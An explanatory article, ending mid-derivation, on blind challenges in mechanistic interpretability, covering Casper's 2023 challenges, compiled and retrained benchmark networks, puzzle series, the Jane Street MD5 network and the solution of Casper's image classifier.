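# Recovering the rule a neural network was trained on from its weights

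## The task and why it was posed

Recovering a hidden rule from a trained neural network is a test problem in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behavior in terms of its internal parts and how they interact. One person, the setter, invents a secret rule. For example, the rule might take two whole numbers and give the label 1 if exactly one of them is odd, and 0 otherwise. The setter labels a few thousand pairs this way, trains a small network on them until it also labels most new pairs correctly, and gives the network to a second person, the solver. The solver has to write down the rule and show how the network computes its answers, and may run the network on any pair and read every number inside it.

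Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, posed the task in February 2023 with two networks, one for images of handwritten digits and one for pairs of numbers. Their rules were much less tidy than the one about odd numbers. Researchers in his field had published some convincing explanations of how networks work, but they had nearly always picked the tasks themselves, and Casper suspected them of cherry-picking tasks they expected to be able to explain. A blind challenge prevents this because someone else picks the task and hides the answer.

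### What the solver has to work with

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training means running the network on labeled examples and repeatedly nudging every weight in the direction that reduces the errors. After training, the weights stay fixed.

The activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, and they change with the input. A neuron is a small unit of the calculation that takes a weighted sum of earlier activations and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. This function is usually ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

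The solver can see all of this, which makes the problem odd. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define the field as the search for intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify low-level details which are "known, but opaque". Even the small transformer described below has more than 200,000 weights, and reading them one by one does not explain how it works.

A convolutional network, a common design for images, slides small grids of weights called filters across the picture. A filter produces a high activation wherever the patch under it resembles the filter's pattern. Later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier ones, and ordinary neurons at the end turn the resulting outputs into a score for each class.

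The transformer is the design behind language models, and a one-layer transformer is about the smallest version worth studying. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used one that takes three symbols: a number *a*, a number *b* and an equals sign. The embedding is a table that supplies a vector of 128 numbers for each symbol. That vector starts off the residual stream, the running total at each position to which every layer adds its output. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions: four attention heads each compute how much to copy from *a* and how much from *b*, and add the mixture to the stream at the equals sign. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a bank of 512 neurons, then works on that one position and adds its own result. A final matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for each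 possible answer, and the highest score wins. In symbols, with $x^{(0)}$ for the stream at the equals sign before the layer:

$$x^{(1)} = x^{(0)} + \text{attention output}, \qquad x^{(2)} = x^{(1)} + W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}\,x^{(1)}), \qquad \text{logits} = W_U\,x^{(2)}$$

The formula leaves out the small constants that the neurons add. If there are only two classes, the network's prediction depends only on the sign of the logit difference, which is the score for one class minus the score for the other. Explaining a two-class network therefore means explaining why this difference is positive on some inputs and negative on others.

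### Experiments on the parts

Researchers study a network's weights and activations to form guesses about how it works, then test those guesses by interfering with the network. In an ablation, they replace part of its activity with a fixed value, often zero or the average over many inputs, and see what gets worse. If nothing does, that part probably did not matter for the task.

Fixing the activity of one part of a network at a set value gives imperfect evidence of whether that part matters, because the value can push the network into a state it never enters in normal use. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues instead for resample-ablation, which replaces the part's activity with its activity on another, randomly drawn input. The part then keeps its usual range of values and loses only its information about the current input, which is closer to what people mean when they say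 that a part does not matter.

Causal scrubbing turns this into a test of a whole explanation. The researcher performs, all at once, every resample-ablation that should be harmless if the explanation is right, and measures how much of the network's behavior remains. Suppose the input is three numbers, and the explanation is that part A checks whether the first exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and the third plays no role. Then, on the input (5, 6, 7), replacing part A's activity with its activity on (8, 0, 4) should be harmless, since 5 and 8 both exceed 3. Part B's replacement activity would have to come from an input whose second number exceeds 3, and anything that responds to the third number can take its activity from any input.

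Redwood's researchers tested three claims about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. When they applied all three together, the network kept 72 percent of its performance, so the claims were roughly right but incomplete. The test also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data, because both allow exactly the same swaps. An explanation that names the wrong feature therefore still passes.

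### Rule, function and mechanism

Stefan Heimersheim, who solved both of Casper's challenges with Marius Hobbhahn, described two tasks in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (StefanHex, 2023). One was to find the labeling function, and the other was to find the mechanism by which the network works. It helps to split the first task in two: finding the labeling rule, which is the short program that assigned the training labels, and finding the learned function, which is the output the trained network gives for each input. The mechanism is the series of steps by which the weights turn an input into an output.

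These can differ even when the network makes no mistakes. A programmer could implement the odd-number rule by adding the two numbers and checking whether the sum is odd, by comparing their last binary digits, or by storing a long table of answers. All three programs compute the same function, so feeding pairs to the network cannot show which one the setter typed, and the network may compute the function in yet another way. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted ways to compute XOR, the function that gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, which is the odd-number rule applied to single bits. They found 56 distinct formulas in AND, OR and NOT that compute it within a modest limit on length. They then trained a tiny network on XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and found 85 different subsets of its neurons and connections that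 each compute XOR perfectly on their own.

The networks' mistakes make the rule harder to identify. Casper's two networks correctly labeled roughly 96 and 97 percent of the inputs he held back from training, and a solver who has only the network cannot tell which inputs it mislabels. If the true rule's label were flipped on a few of those inputs, the altered rule would be false but would agree with the network more often than the true rule does. Agreement with the network is therefore not enough to identify the labeling rule, and the solver needs another criterion, such as a preference for short programs. Casper left the errors in on purpose because he thought the models engineers have to deal with rarely settle on a neat programmatic solution, so a challenge in which the network had done so would be too easy.

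People have recovered one of the three without the others. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Casper reports that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the number-pair network works without recovering its labeling rule. He also reports that another entrant, helped by a hint, found the image network's rule just by playing with the model, without identifying a mechanism. In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series of monthly challenges still running in 2026, the organizers announce the task (for example, counting the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten), so the solver looks only for the algorithm inside the network.

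### The standard example of a chosen task

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 10 plus 3 makes 1. Nanda and colleagues trained the transformer described above to add modulo 113, on 30 percent of all the possible pairs, and worked out how it did so. The embedding places each number on several circles at once, storing $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ for five values of *k*. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. The last step then gives each candidate answer *c* a score close to

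$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

All five waves in the formula peak where *c* equals *a* + *b*, and elsewhere they mostly cancel. The formula accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network markedly worse, while keeping only those five made it better.

Casper did not dispute the quality of this work, and counted it among the explanations that left little room for doubt. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circles as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but later researchers have disagreed about how the network uses them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that some networks add the two angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described (the Clock), while very similar ones average the two points on the circle and work from the midpoint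 (the Pizza). In a Pizza network, each wave carries an extra factor $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$, so its amplitude depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that both are versions of a more abstract procedure, in which groups of neurons each narrow down the set of possible answers and the network takes the overlap.

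In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found nearly the same disc-shaped pattern of activity in both and concluded that the Clock does not arise in practice. Results in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) may conflict with this conclusion. Its networks score 0.976 or higher on one of Zhong and colleagues' own measures, where higher scores indicate a Clock; the original Clock network scored 0.85 and the Pizza 0.17. The same paper also gives a reason for caution about percentages like the 95 above, because formulas of the Clock type account for 81 percent of the variation in an artificial Pizza, and vice versa.

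The task was elementary and everyone knew the rule in advance, yet nearly four years later researchers still disagree about part of the mechanism. This suggests that chosen tasks are harder than Casper implied, but it also supports him by suggesting that knowing the answer beforehand can make an explanation look more complete than it is.

### Casper's complaint

Modular addition was on a list with other tasks, including curve detectors in an image model and attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Casper's first objection was to how the tasks were chosen. Researchers mostly did not explain their choices, and none of the tasks had any special importance for safety. If researchers try several tasks and write up only the one that works, the published record will make the methods look better than they are, much as a scientist who runs many statistical tests and reports only the significant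 one will seem to have discovered something. Casper did not show that anyone had done this, but he argued that readers had no way to rule it out.

He also thought that by choosing these tasks, the field had avoided the hardest part of mechanistic interpretability, which is coming up with hypotheses. Anyone can think of several ways to add two numbers on a clock, so the researcher starts with good hypotheses and only has to check them against the weights. But people train neural networks precisely for the problems that nobody knows how to write a program for, and there the hypotheses have to come from somewhere else.

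The task researchers choose to explain can also be narrower than its name suggests. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to the store and John gives something to someone. The procedure they described was to collect the names, drop any that occur twice, and output the remaining one, here Mary. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob about Charlie's birthday and mentions what Charlie wants, and Bob then buys the present and gives it to someone. The procedure yields Alice, but GPT-2 small correctly output Charlie, so it was doing something the explanation did not cover.

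Casper called all this "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), he said that the field needed a mix of exploratory and applied work, that most safety-minded interpretability research went into basic understanding, and that it is hard to tell whether such research is making progress until somebody applies it. He wanted it applied to finding faults that ordinary testing misses, such as a trojan, which is a hidden trigger for bad behavior. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs would almost never find the trigger.

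He said that solving the challenge would be, to the best of his knowledge, the first time anyone in the AI safety interpretability community had mechanistically explained a network's solution to a task they had not chosen themselves. He also argued that a method that failed on his networks was unlikely to do much for safety, because those networks were surely far easier to understand than a powerful system in real use.

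The first claim is about the historical record, and Casper hedged it appropriately. The second assumes that small networks are the easy case, which is plausible but not obvious. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, writing on their Transformer Circuits Thread in January 2024, described trying to understand networks that classify handwritten digits. A network without a hidden layer was easy to read, since each pixel counts for or against each digit, but with one hidden layer the neurons looked inscrutable. The team found the problem harder than expected and eventually moved on to language models, which the field had already partly explained. Their experience supports Casper's suspicion that the successes did not reflect how the methods do on ordinary tasks. It also makes failure on a small network somewhat less damning for a method.

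### The defense of toy problems

In his retrospective, Casper conceded that his two challenges had been "completely toy" and wrote that future ones should not be. A reader objected in the comments that toy problems are open to more people, are easy to retry, and can isolate one part of a difficulty so that progress can come in steps. The reader added that they let immature ideas develop before anyone would put serious resources behind them, and that whatever fails to scale can be discarded later. The reader thought this mattered more in a field still unsure of its basic concepts, which they compared to astronomy before heliocentrism. Another reader, responding to Casper's original critique, had pointed out that science is full of toy problems whose solutions led to theories that worked on real ones.

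Casper accepted the point about science in general, but he answered that toy problems in interpretability differ in kind from real ones, because a human can supply the hypothesis for a toy problem. He also argued that toy work ought at some point to produce tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives, and after six years he saw no clear trend in that direction. Some of the field's defenders want much the same thing. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which argues for deep theories of how models work, also asks researchers to analyze problems that matter instead of only toy problems that show off a method.

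The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests, because "toy" and "cherry-picked" are different faults. Casper's networks were toys, since they were tiny and their rules had no practical use. They took few resources to attempt, and they isolated the single difficulty of forming a hypothesis about a network without knowing the answer in advance. The first reader claimed these merits for toy problems in general. They do much less to justify letting the solver choose the task, since a task that someone else has chosen can be just as small and require as few resources.

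## Setting a fair challenge

A blind challenge is still a poor test if people can find the rule without looking inside the network, or if the rule is so hard that nobody learns much from the failed attempts. The setter also has to decide where the weights come from, what to publish with them and what to accept as an answer. Casper made these choices publicly and later regretted one of them.

### Picking the rule

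Having someone else choose the task stops the solver from cherry-picking, but the setter can cherry-pick too, because setters usually want someone to succeed. McDougall (2023), in *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp*, collected the puzzles he had set to accompany ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers. In his October post, *Mech Interp Challenge*, he reported that the September puzzle had drawn fewer strong solutions than the August one, which he attributed to its difficulty. For October he chose a much simpler network, which he expected people to reverse-engineer completely. This is good teaching, but it would be circular as a measure of what interpretability researchers can do, because the setter would keep adjusting the tasks until the methods worked.

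Casper avoided overly simple rules, though he promised that the image rule could be described in one sentence. He expected both challenges to remain unsolved for longer than they did. Other setters have been no better at predicting difficulty. Alejandro Acelas, who designed three challenges during a research fellowship, had made only preliminary attempts at two of them and thought they might be intractable. The trading firm Jane Street was not sure that anyone could solve the puzzle it published in February 2025, and it credited luck for getting the difficulty about right. A setter who publishes a series of increasingly complex rules does not need to predict difficulty as accurately, because the point at which solvers start to fail is more informative than a single success or failure.

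### Trained, compiled or retrained weights

Casper trained his networks in the ordinary way, on labels that his rules produced. This gives solvers a realistic problem, but it leaves the setter with an incomplete answer key. Casper knew the labeling rules and could measure the functions the networks learned, but he did not know the mechanisms that computed them. When a solver explained how a network worked, Casper could judge the evidence but had no known mechanism to compare the explanation with.

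A setter who wants a complete key can skip training and translate a program directly into weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, described a compiler that does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Some RASP operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does. This program computes what fraction of the symbols so far are the letter x:

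```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Suppose the input is x, a, c, x. The first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the second line marks that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the 1s and 0s over the marked positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the first line into an MLP layer that writes the 1s and 0s into a dimension of the residual stream reserved for them. It turns the other two lines into an attention head that attends equally to every position so far and writes the average into another reserved dimension. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, and the remaining 12 hold the input and a few constants.

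When a network is compiled from a program, the labeling rule, the learned function and the mechanism are all known in advance, so the setter can mark any part of an answer right or wrong. But compiled networks look very little like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, which makes the program easier to recover. In *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, the author generated random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained a second network on about 550,000 examples to turn the weights back into code. The paper reports that 73 percent of the resulting programs were equivalent to the originals. The author did not expect the decompiler to work on trained networks, because their weight matrices look almost random, while compiled ones contain clean lines and triangles.

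Generating programs at random also reduces, but does not eliminate, human influence over the choice of rule. The author had to discard most of the generated programs, many because Tracr could not compile them or took too long, and worried that the rest covered too little of the space of possible programs.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by training a single matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The x-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. Another network, compiled to sort numbers, works out each number's position in the sorted list and stores it as a category, with one dimension for each possible position. After compression it still sorted almost perfectly, but its intermediate results no longer matched the original's, apparently because it now stored the position as a single quantity. Training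 just one matrix had changed the network enough that the program it was compiled from no longer described it correctly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation" of an interpretability method.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found a way to train all the weights while keeping the mechanism under control. They start from a compiled network *H* and assign each of its attention heads and MLP layers to a part of a new, untrained network *N*, which has some attention heads to spare. They then train *N* with resample-ablations. While both networks process an input *b*, the researchers replace the activity of one part *V* of *H* with its activity on another input *s*, make the corresponding replacement in *N*, and adjust *N*'s weights to bring the two outputs together. If $H_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$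 stands for the output of *H* after the replacement, and $\Pi(V)$ for the part of *N* that corresponds to *V*, training reduces

$$\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\big(H_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

This earlier technique has a loophole, because the spare parts of *N* can still do some of the work. Gupta and colleagues closed it with a second penalty. They also replace the activity of each spare part *U*, and penalize any departure from the correct output $y_b$:

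$$\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{U\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Of the 86 networks they made this way, 85 follow compiled programs, and one follows a simplified version of the procedure that Wang and colleagues had proposed as GPT-2 small's way of completing sentences with names. In the 16 networks studied most closely, both kinds of replacement always gave the expected output on data held back from training.

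The retrained networks' weights do look more natural than those of the compiled networks. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plotted, the values in one weight matrix had a spread very close to that in an ordinarily trained network. ACDC, an automatic method for finding the parts of a network responsible for a behavior, also behaved more like it does on ordinary networks when applied to the retrained networks than to the compiled ones. But the retrained networks still showed a sign of their unusual origin: their gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes inside the network, were very small. Gupta and colleagues used these networks to compare interpretability methods. ACDC, which replaces activity, clearly beat a rival that relies on gradients, although earlier tests on other networks had not shown a clear difference between the two. The small gradients may explain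 part of that result, as the researchers acknowledge, but another gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC.

Known answers therefore let a setter grade the mechanism, which Casper could not do. But the goal is to find the kind of mechanism that ordinary training produces and nobody chose, whereas the InterpBench networks follow a plan that someone had already written in a language designed for people. A method that fails on them is probably inadequate, but one that succeeds still has to be tested on a network like Casper's.

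### Hints and the black-box baseline

Besides publishing the weights, Casper told solvers that there were two labels and how accurate each network was. For the number pairs, he also gave them a picture of the correct label for every pair, next to a picture of the network's labels.

The picture of the network's labels gave solvers no new information, because there are fewer than 13,000 pairs and anyone could run the network on all of them to draw the same picture. The picture of the correct labels also showed which pairs the network gets wrong, which helped solvers reject a false rule that copies those mistakes. Casper did not mind this, because he was asking for the program behind the labels, not the labels themselves.

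Casper came to regret the hint he gave for the image network. The network's rule compared every picture of a digit with one reference image, and Casper published that image with a note that it might be helpful. This was enough for one person to find the rule by playing with the model. Someone with the image can, for example, feed it to the network, distort it a little at a time and watch when the label changes. Casper was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have solved the challenge without the hint. He may well be right, but nobody ran the challenge without it.

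The leak broke no rules, since Casper allowed any method of finding the labeling rule. But it meant that a correct answer no longer showed that looking inside the network helped, because a person could find the rule from the outside.

Every challenge therefore needs a black-box baseline, which is what solvers can find from inputs and outputs alone. To measure it, the setter could give some people the same hints and time, and let them run the network but not see its weights. The setter should also run a program that searches for short formulas matching the network's outputs. For the number pairs, the baseline already includes the whole learned function, so a solver who examines the weights can improve on it only by finding the mechanism or getting closer to the labeling rule. The mechanism is less likely to leak, because networks that work differently can give identical outputs. Even so, a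 solver who has found the rule from inputs and outputs has a much better idea of what to look for in the weights.

Acelas instead tried to forbid the shortcuts. In one of the three challenges, the network checks whether a sequence is a palindrome, but Acelas has set all the weights of one attention head to zero. The solver has to work out what the head should do and write its weights by hand. The solver may not use gradient descent, the usual training procedure, or the original weights, which were available online.

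Another of Acelas's networks adds binary numbers of one or two digits when the input is short. On longer inputs, with numbers of up to seven digits, it does something related but different, which solvers have to predict. They may run the network only on short inputs, and they may not work out its output on long ones by multiplying the matrices themselves. They do receive the vectors that encode the later positions, so they have everything the network learned. This challenge comes closest to testing whether understanding a network's parts lets people predict its behavior in new situations.

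The remaining network reads 12 numbers and copies every other one, except when the input fits one of five secret patterns, such as every number being a multiple of three. About 10,000 inputs fit each pattern, and together they make up less than 0.001 percent of all possible inputs. Solvers have to understand the patterns well enough to give the right output for several hundred new examples of each. Acelas asked them not to run the network on more than about a thousand inputs at once. A random batch of that size has less than a 1 percent chance of containing a special input, but a determined person could run many batches, and Acelas admitted that the limit was hard to define. Setters can only prohibit shortcuts they have thought of, but a baseline can reveal others.

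### What counts as an answer, and who judges

Solvers of Acelas's challenges upload their answers to a website that scores them automatically on held-out data. The answer is a file of weights for the palindrome network and a program that predicts the network's output for the others. The score doesn't depend on a judge's opinion or the quality of a write-up. But it measures only whether the answer behaves correctly, so a solver who cheated by training the missing attention head would get the same score as one who understood it.

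The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a much larger competition in 2026, also used automatic scoring. Participants had until October 25 to submit software that examines a language model answering an olympiad mathematics problem and decides whether its reasoning is robust or depends on a spurious pattern. The organizers rank entries by accuracy on a hidden test set and will hold a workshop on December 11. They identified the models that relied on spurious patterns by changing problems and seeing how the models' answers changed, a method called counterfactual evaluation. The answer key therefore came from tests of the models' inputs and outputs, and it would be useful to know how well an entrant could do with such tests alone.

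Casper relied on human judgment instead. He allowed every kind of tool, including older ones such as saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. To win, solvers had to submit the labeling program, a mechanistic explanation and enough evidence for that explanation. They could find the program by any means and then use it to look for the mechanism. Casper made the final decision, possibly with Neel Nanda, lead author of the modular addition work. Nanda also helped him fund the prizes, which were $1,500 in charitable donations.

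A human judge can respond to an answer that nobody planned for. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the number-pair network worked, but argued that recovering its labeling program from the weights was not feasible. Casper could have refused them the win, and noted that one of the main points of the challenge had been to show how hard this was. He decided that refusing would be wrong because their solution was thorough and taught him something, so he declared the challenge solved "just with an asterisk". That seems fair to the solvers, but it also means that Casper relaxed the standard after seeing the answer, and that "solved" refers to different achievements in the two challenges. Grading the rule, the mechanism and the match accuracy (the share of inputs on which the answer agrees with the network) separately would have avoided the asterisk, especially if Casper had set the requirements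 beforehand.

In McDougall's puzzles, as in the Bau Lab's, entrants are told the task and have to find only the mechanism. In the Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), the April puzzle, one network finds the largest of several single digits, and a bigger one does the same for numbers up to 99, which it receives as separate digits. Entrants submit a notebook that explains the algorithm, with plots to support each claim. Each notebook resembles a short research paper, and someone has to read it to assess it.

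A challenge can announce the network's task without giving away its method. McDougall's September 2023 network added numbers digit by digit, so it had to compute when to carry a 1, and few people would guess how it did so from the word "addition". According to his *Mech Interp Challenge*, an attention head attends to whichever of the two digits comes first in the order 0, 9, 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5, and there is a carry exactly when that digit is 5 or more. This works for every pair because a 0 never produces a carry, a 9 always does unless the other digit is 0, a 1 never does unless the other digit is 9, and so on down the list.

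The network in Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), the May puzzle, has 9,600 weights and counts how many different letters from a to j occur in a string of ten. According to one solution, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, it divides the alphabet into four groups and counts each with a different attention head in its second layer. One head detects only b, and another only f. For a, d, g and h, the first layer marks the positions after each letter, so that a late position records which of the four have appeared, and a third head reads this record. The last head counts c, e, i and j. It normally attends to a marker at the start of the string, which lowers the count, and each of these four letters weakens that attention and so raises the count by about one.

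The solver tested the division by fixing each of these heads at its average activity. Accuracy fell to zero on strings containing the fixed head's letters and stayed at 100 percent on strings without them. This is strong evidence for the four groups, but it does not by itself confirm the detailed explanation of each one.

These puzzles isolate the search for the mechanism. Since the solver already knows what the network computes, they do not test whether anyone can form a hypothesis about an unknown task. For his October network, McDougall also wanted adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make the network fail, and an explanation of why they work. This was a good addition because solvers cannot infer the network's mistakes from the announced task. The Bau Lab paused its series for the summer and promised a new puzzle for September 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early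 December.

### The Jane Street puzzle

Jane Street wrote its network by hand and announced almost nothing about it. The Jane Street puzzle page offered a file of weights, a short story about finding it under a burial mound, advice to start with the last two layers, and one example, in which the input "vegetable dog" produces the output 0. Nearly every other input also produces 0, so the black-box baseline (what a person could learn by only running the network) was close to nothing.

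Alex, a final-year university student, started working on the network after a roommate had spent two nights on it and quit. Every weight was a whole number, which ordinary training would not produce, so Alex concluded that somebody had designed the network. It was also extremely deep, with 2,721 layers of weights according to another write-up, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026).

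The last two layers turned out to be a test of whether two 16-byte numbers are equal. For each byte *v* that arrives from the earlier layers, there is a fixed target *x*, and three neurons together compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v-x-1)\;-\;2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-x)\;+\;\mathrm{ReLU}(v-x+1)$$

If *v* is smaller than *x*, all three terms are zero. If *v* equals *x*, only the last term is nonzero, and the total is 1. If *v* is larger, ReLU leaves the terms unchanged and they cancel, because $(v-x-1)-2(v-x)+(v-x+1)=0$. The final neuron sums the results for all 16 bytes and subtracts 15, so it fires only if every byte matches. An input with 15 correct bytes gives the same 0 as an input with none, which helps explain why solvers could not simply use gradients to work back from the desired output to an input.

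Alex could read the 16 target bytes from the constants in the second-to-last layer, but he still had to find an input that made the rest of the network produce them. After hours of looking for recognizable pieces, he translated the whole network into an integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities over whole numbers. He gave it to standard software, which ran for a long time without finishing.

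He then tried to shrink the problem. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80 percent of the nodes only passed a value along, so he merged them with the nodes that fed them. Where all the incoming weights were positive, the sum was never negative, so he could remove the ReLU. He also combined nodes with exactly the same inputs. These and similar steps reduced about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the software still did not finish.

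Next Alex worked out the largest value that each node could take. Many could only be 0 or 1, so he switched to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a list of logical conditions. The solver reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 in a day but got no further. According to Jane Street, he had by then spent many days on the puzzle and made effectively no progress.

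At this point Alex stopped analyzing the network and thought about the person who had made it. The puzzle presumably had an interesting solution. Software would probably have cracked a network of random weights, so the designer must have built in something that resists search. A hash function, which turns a text into a short fingerprint and is very hard to run backwards, fits this description. Alex asked ChatGPT for common examples. A plot of the layer sizes showed the same pattern of 48 layers repeating 32 times, so he also asked which hash functions use 32 blocks of computation. ChatGPT answered that nearly all of them do, which supported the idea of a hash function without singling one out. He then typed some strings into the network, computed several hashes of each with separate programs, and compared them with the activity in the second-to-last layer. Of the common hash functions, only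 MD5 matched.

He then noticed that the match failed for inputs of more than 32 characters, and hoped this was a deliberate clue. Using an implementation of MD5 as a guide, he matched the network's neurons to the algorithm's variables and traced the fault to the first seven layers, which record the input's length. A length of 384 bits should be stored as the bytes 128, 1, 0, 0, because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384, but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. This took two days and brought him no closer to an answer. He wrote to Jane Street about the bug and learned that it was an accident.

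The last step was much simpler. The designer had made the hash easy to crack by guessing, and had left hints that the input was two lowercase English words separated by a space, like "vegetable dog". Alex had already tried all 100 million pairs of the 10,000 most popular words, but the answer was only in a longer list.

Alex found the equality test, the 16 target bytes and the 32 repeated blocks in the weights, and he could not have checked for MD5 without seeing the activity inside the network. But he got unstuck by guessing what a puzzle designer would find interesting, while 75,000 nodes were still unexplained. He also relied on the designer's hints for the two-word format. His most impressive piece of interpretability, tracing a bug the designer did not know about, came only after he knew which algorithm to look for. This fits Casper's view that hypotheses are the hard part.

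Nobody designs the mechanism of an ordinarily trained network, so guessing at a designer's intentions would not have helped Alex find one. But a person still chooses the labeling rule in a blind challenge, so a solver working on Casper's image network could reason that Casper had picked something fairly complicated that still fit into one sentence. Drawing the rules at random from a large set of programs would remove most of that advantage.

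## First worked case: an image classifier

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked on both of Casper's networks during a hackathon in 2023. By early May they had an answer for the image network, and Casper confirmed it. The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, drawn in white and grey on a black grid of 28 by 28 pixels. Casper's rule put about half of them in class 1 and the rest in class 0. The class numbers don't refer to the digits, so a picture of a 7 could belong to either class. Solvers could download the pictures but not Casper's labels.

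Heimersheim, who posts as StefanHex, lists the network's layers. Two convolutional layers reduce the image to 400 numbers, a layer of 200 neurons takes weighted sums of those numbers, and the last layer turns the 200 activations into one score for each class.

### Working back from the output

With two classes, only the logit difference matters. If $h$ is the list of 200 activations, and $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the last layer's weights for the two classes, then

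$$\text{logit}_1-\text{logit}_0=(w_1-w_0)\cdot h+\text{constant}$$

Subtracting one set of weights from the other therefore gives a single number per neuron, measuring how strongly that neuron's activation pushes the answer toward class 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn called this list of 200 numbers the logit-difference direction. It depends only on the last layer's trained weights, so a solver can compute it before knowing what the network does. The remaining task was to find out what the 200 neurons respond to.

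They ran the pictures through the network and recorded the activations, which formed a cloud of points in 200 dimensions. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the points vary most. Two directions accounted for roughly 90 percent of the variation, so they could plot the cloud in two dimensions without losing much.

The points formed a V. Images the network assigned to class 0 lay near the corner at the bottom, and class 1 images ran up both arms. Height on the plot therefore nearly determined the class, while horizontal position showed which arm an image was on. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn fitted a line to each arm with a quick regression, then focused more on the arms than on the plot's axes.

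We would expect a V if class 1 contains both extremes of some quantity. Suppose the network computes a quantity $s$ and should answer 1 when $s$ is above 2 or below −2. The last layer can only take a weighted sum of activations and add a constant, and no multiple of $s$ plus a constant is positive at both extremes and negative in the middle. Two neurons can solve this by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2-s)$. At most one of them is active on any picture, and their sum minus a small constant is positive only at the extremes. On a plot of one neuron against the other, every picture falls on one of two lines that meet where both neurons output zero.

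### What the neurons respond to

To find out what the quantity was, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used feature visualization, which generates an image that makes a chosen neuron or direction as active as possible. They first tried it on the logit-difference direction, the two principal components and the two arms, but the images weren't very clear. They then made one image for each of the 200 neurons. Some looked like a handwritten 1, and some like its photographic negative.

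Each arm depended mostly on a few neurons, and these were the ones with recognizable images. The neurons that moved a picture out along the right arm had images that looked like a 1, with some stripes, and those for the left arm had images that looked like the negative of a 1.

All the neurons that mattered pushed toward class 1 when active. One would normally expect a two-class network to have neurons for each class. The lack of neurons for class 0 suggested that the network defaulted to that class when it detected nothing.

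Heimersheim and Hobbhahn now had reason to think the network measured how much a picture resembled a 1. Casper's clue image was a 1, so they marked it on the plot and found it was the farthest point on the right arm. A solver without the hint could have found the picture by looking there, which supports Casper's belief that the pair did not need the hint. The farthest picture on the left arm was a 0, which did not help them. Eventually they went back to the neuron images, made a negative of the clue by subtracting every pixel from 1, and fed it to the network. This negative matched the direction of the left arm perfectly.

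### Turning the resemblance into a formula

To become a labeling rule, "looks like this 1 or like its negative" needs a way to measure the likeness and a threshold for how much is enough. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tried several measures. For each, they drew a histogram to see whether it separated the network's two classes cleanly, and plotted it against the first principal component to see how closely the two varied together. The plot was more useful for improving a guess because it gave a continuous indication of how good the guess was, while the class labels gave only a yes or no for each picture.

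The best measure they found was a dot product. For a picture $x$ and clue $c$, it multiplies each pixel of the picture by the matching pixel of the clue and adds up the results. They took the picture's dot product with the clue and subtracted its dot product with the negative. Since $x\cdot c-x\cdot(1-c)=2\,x\cdot(c-\tfrac12)$, the same information is in the single score

$$s(x)=\sum_i x_i\,(c_i-\tfrac12)$$

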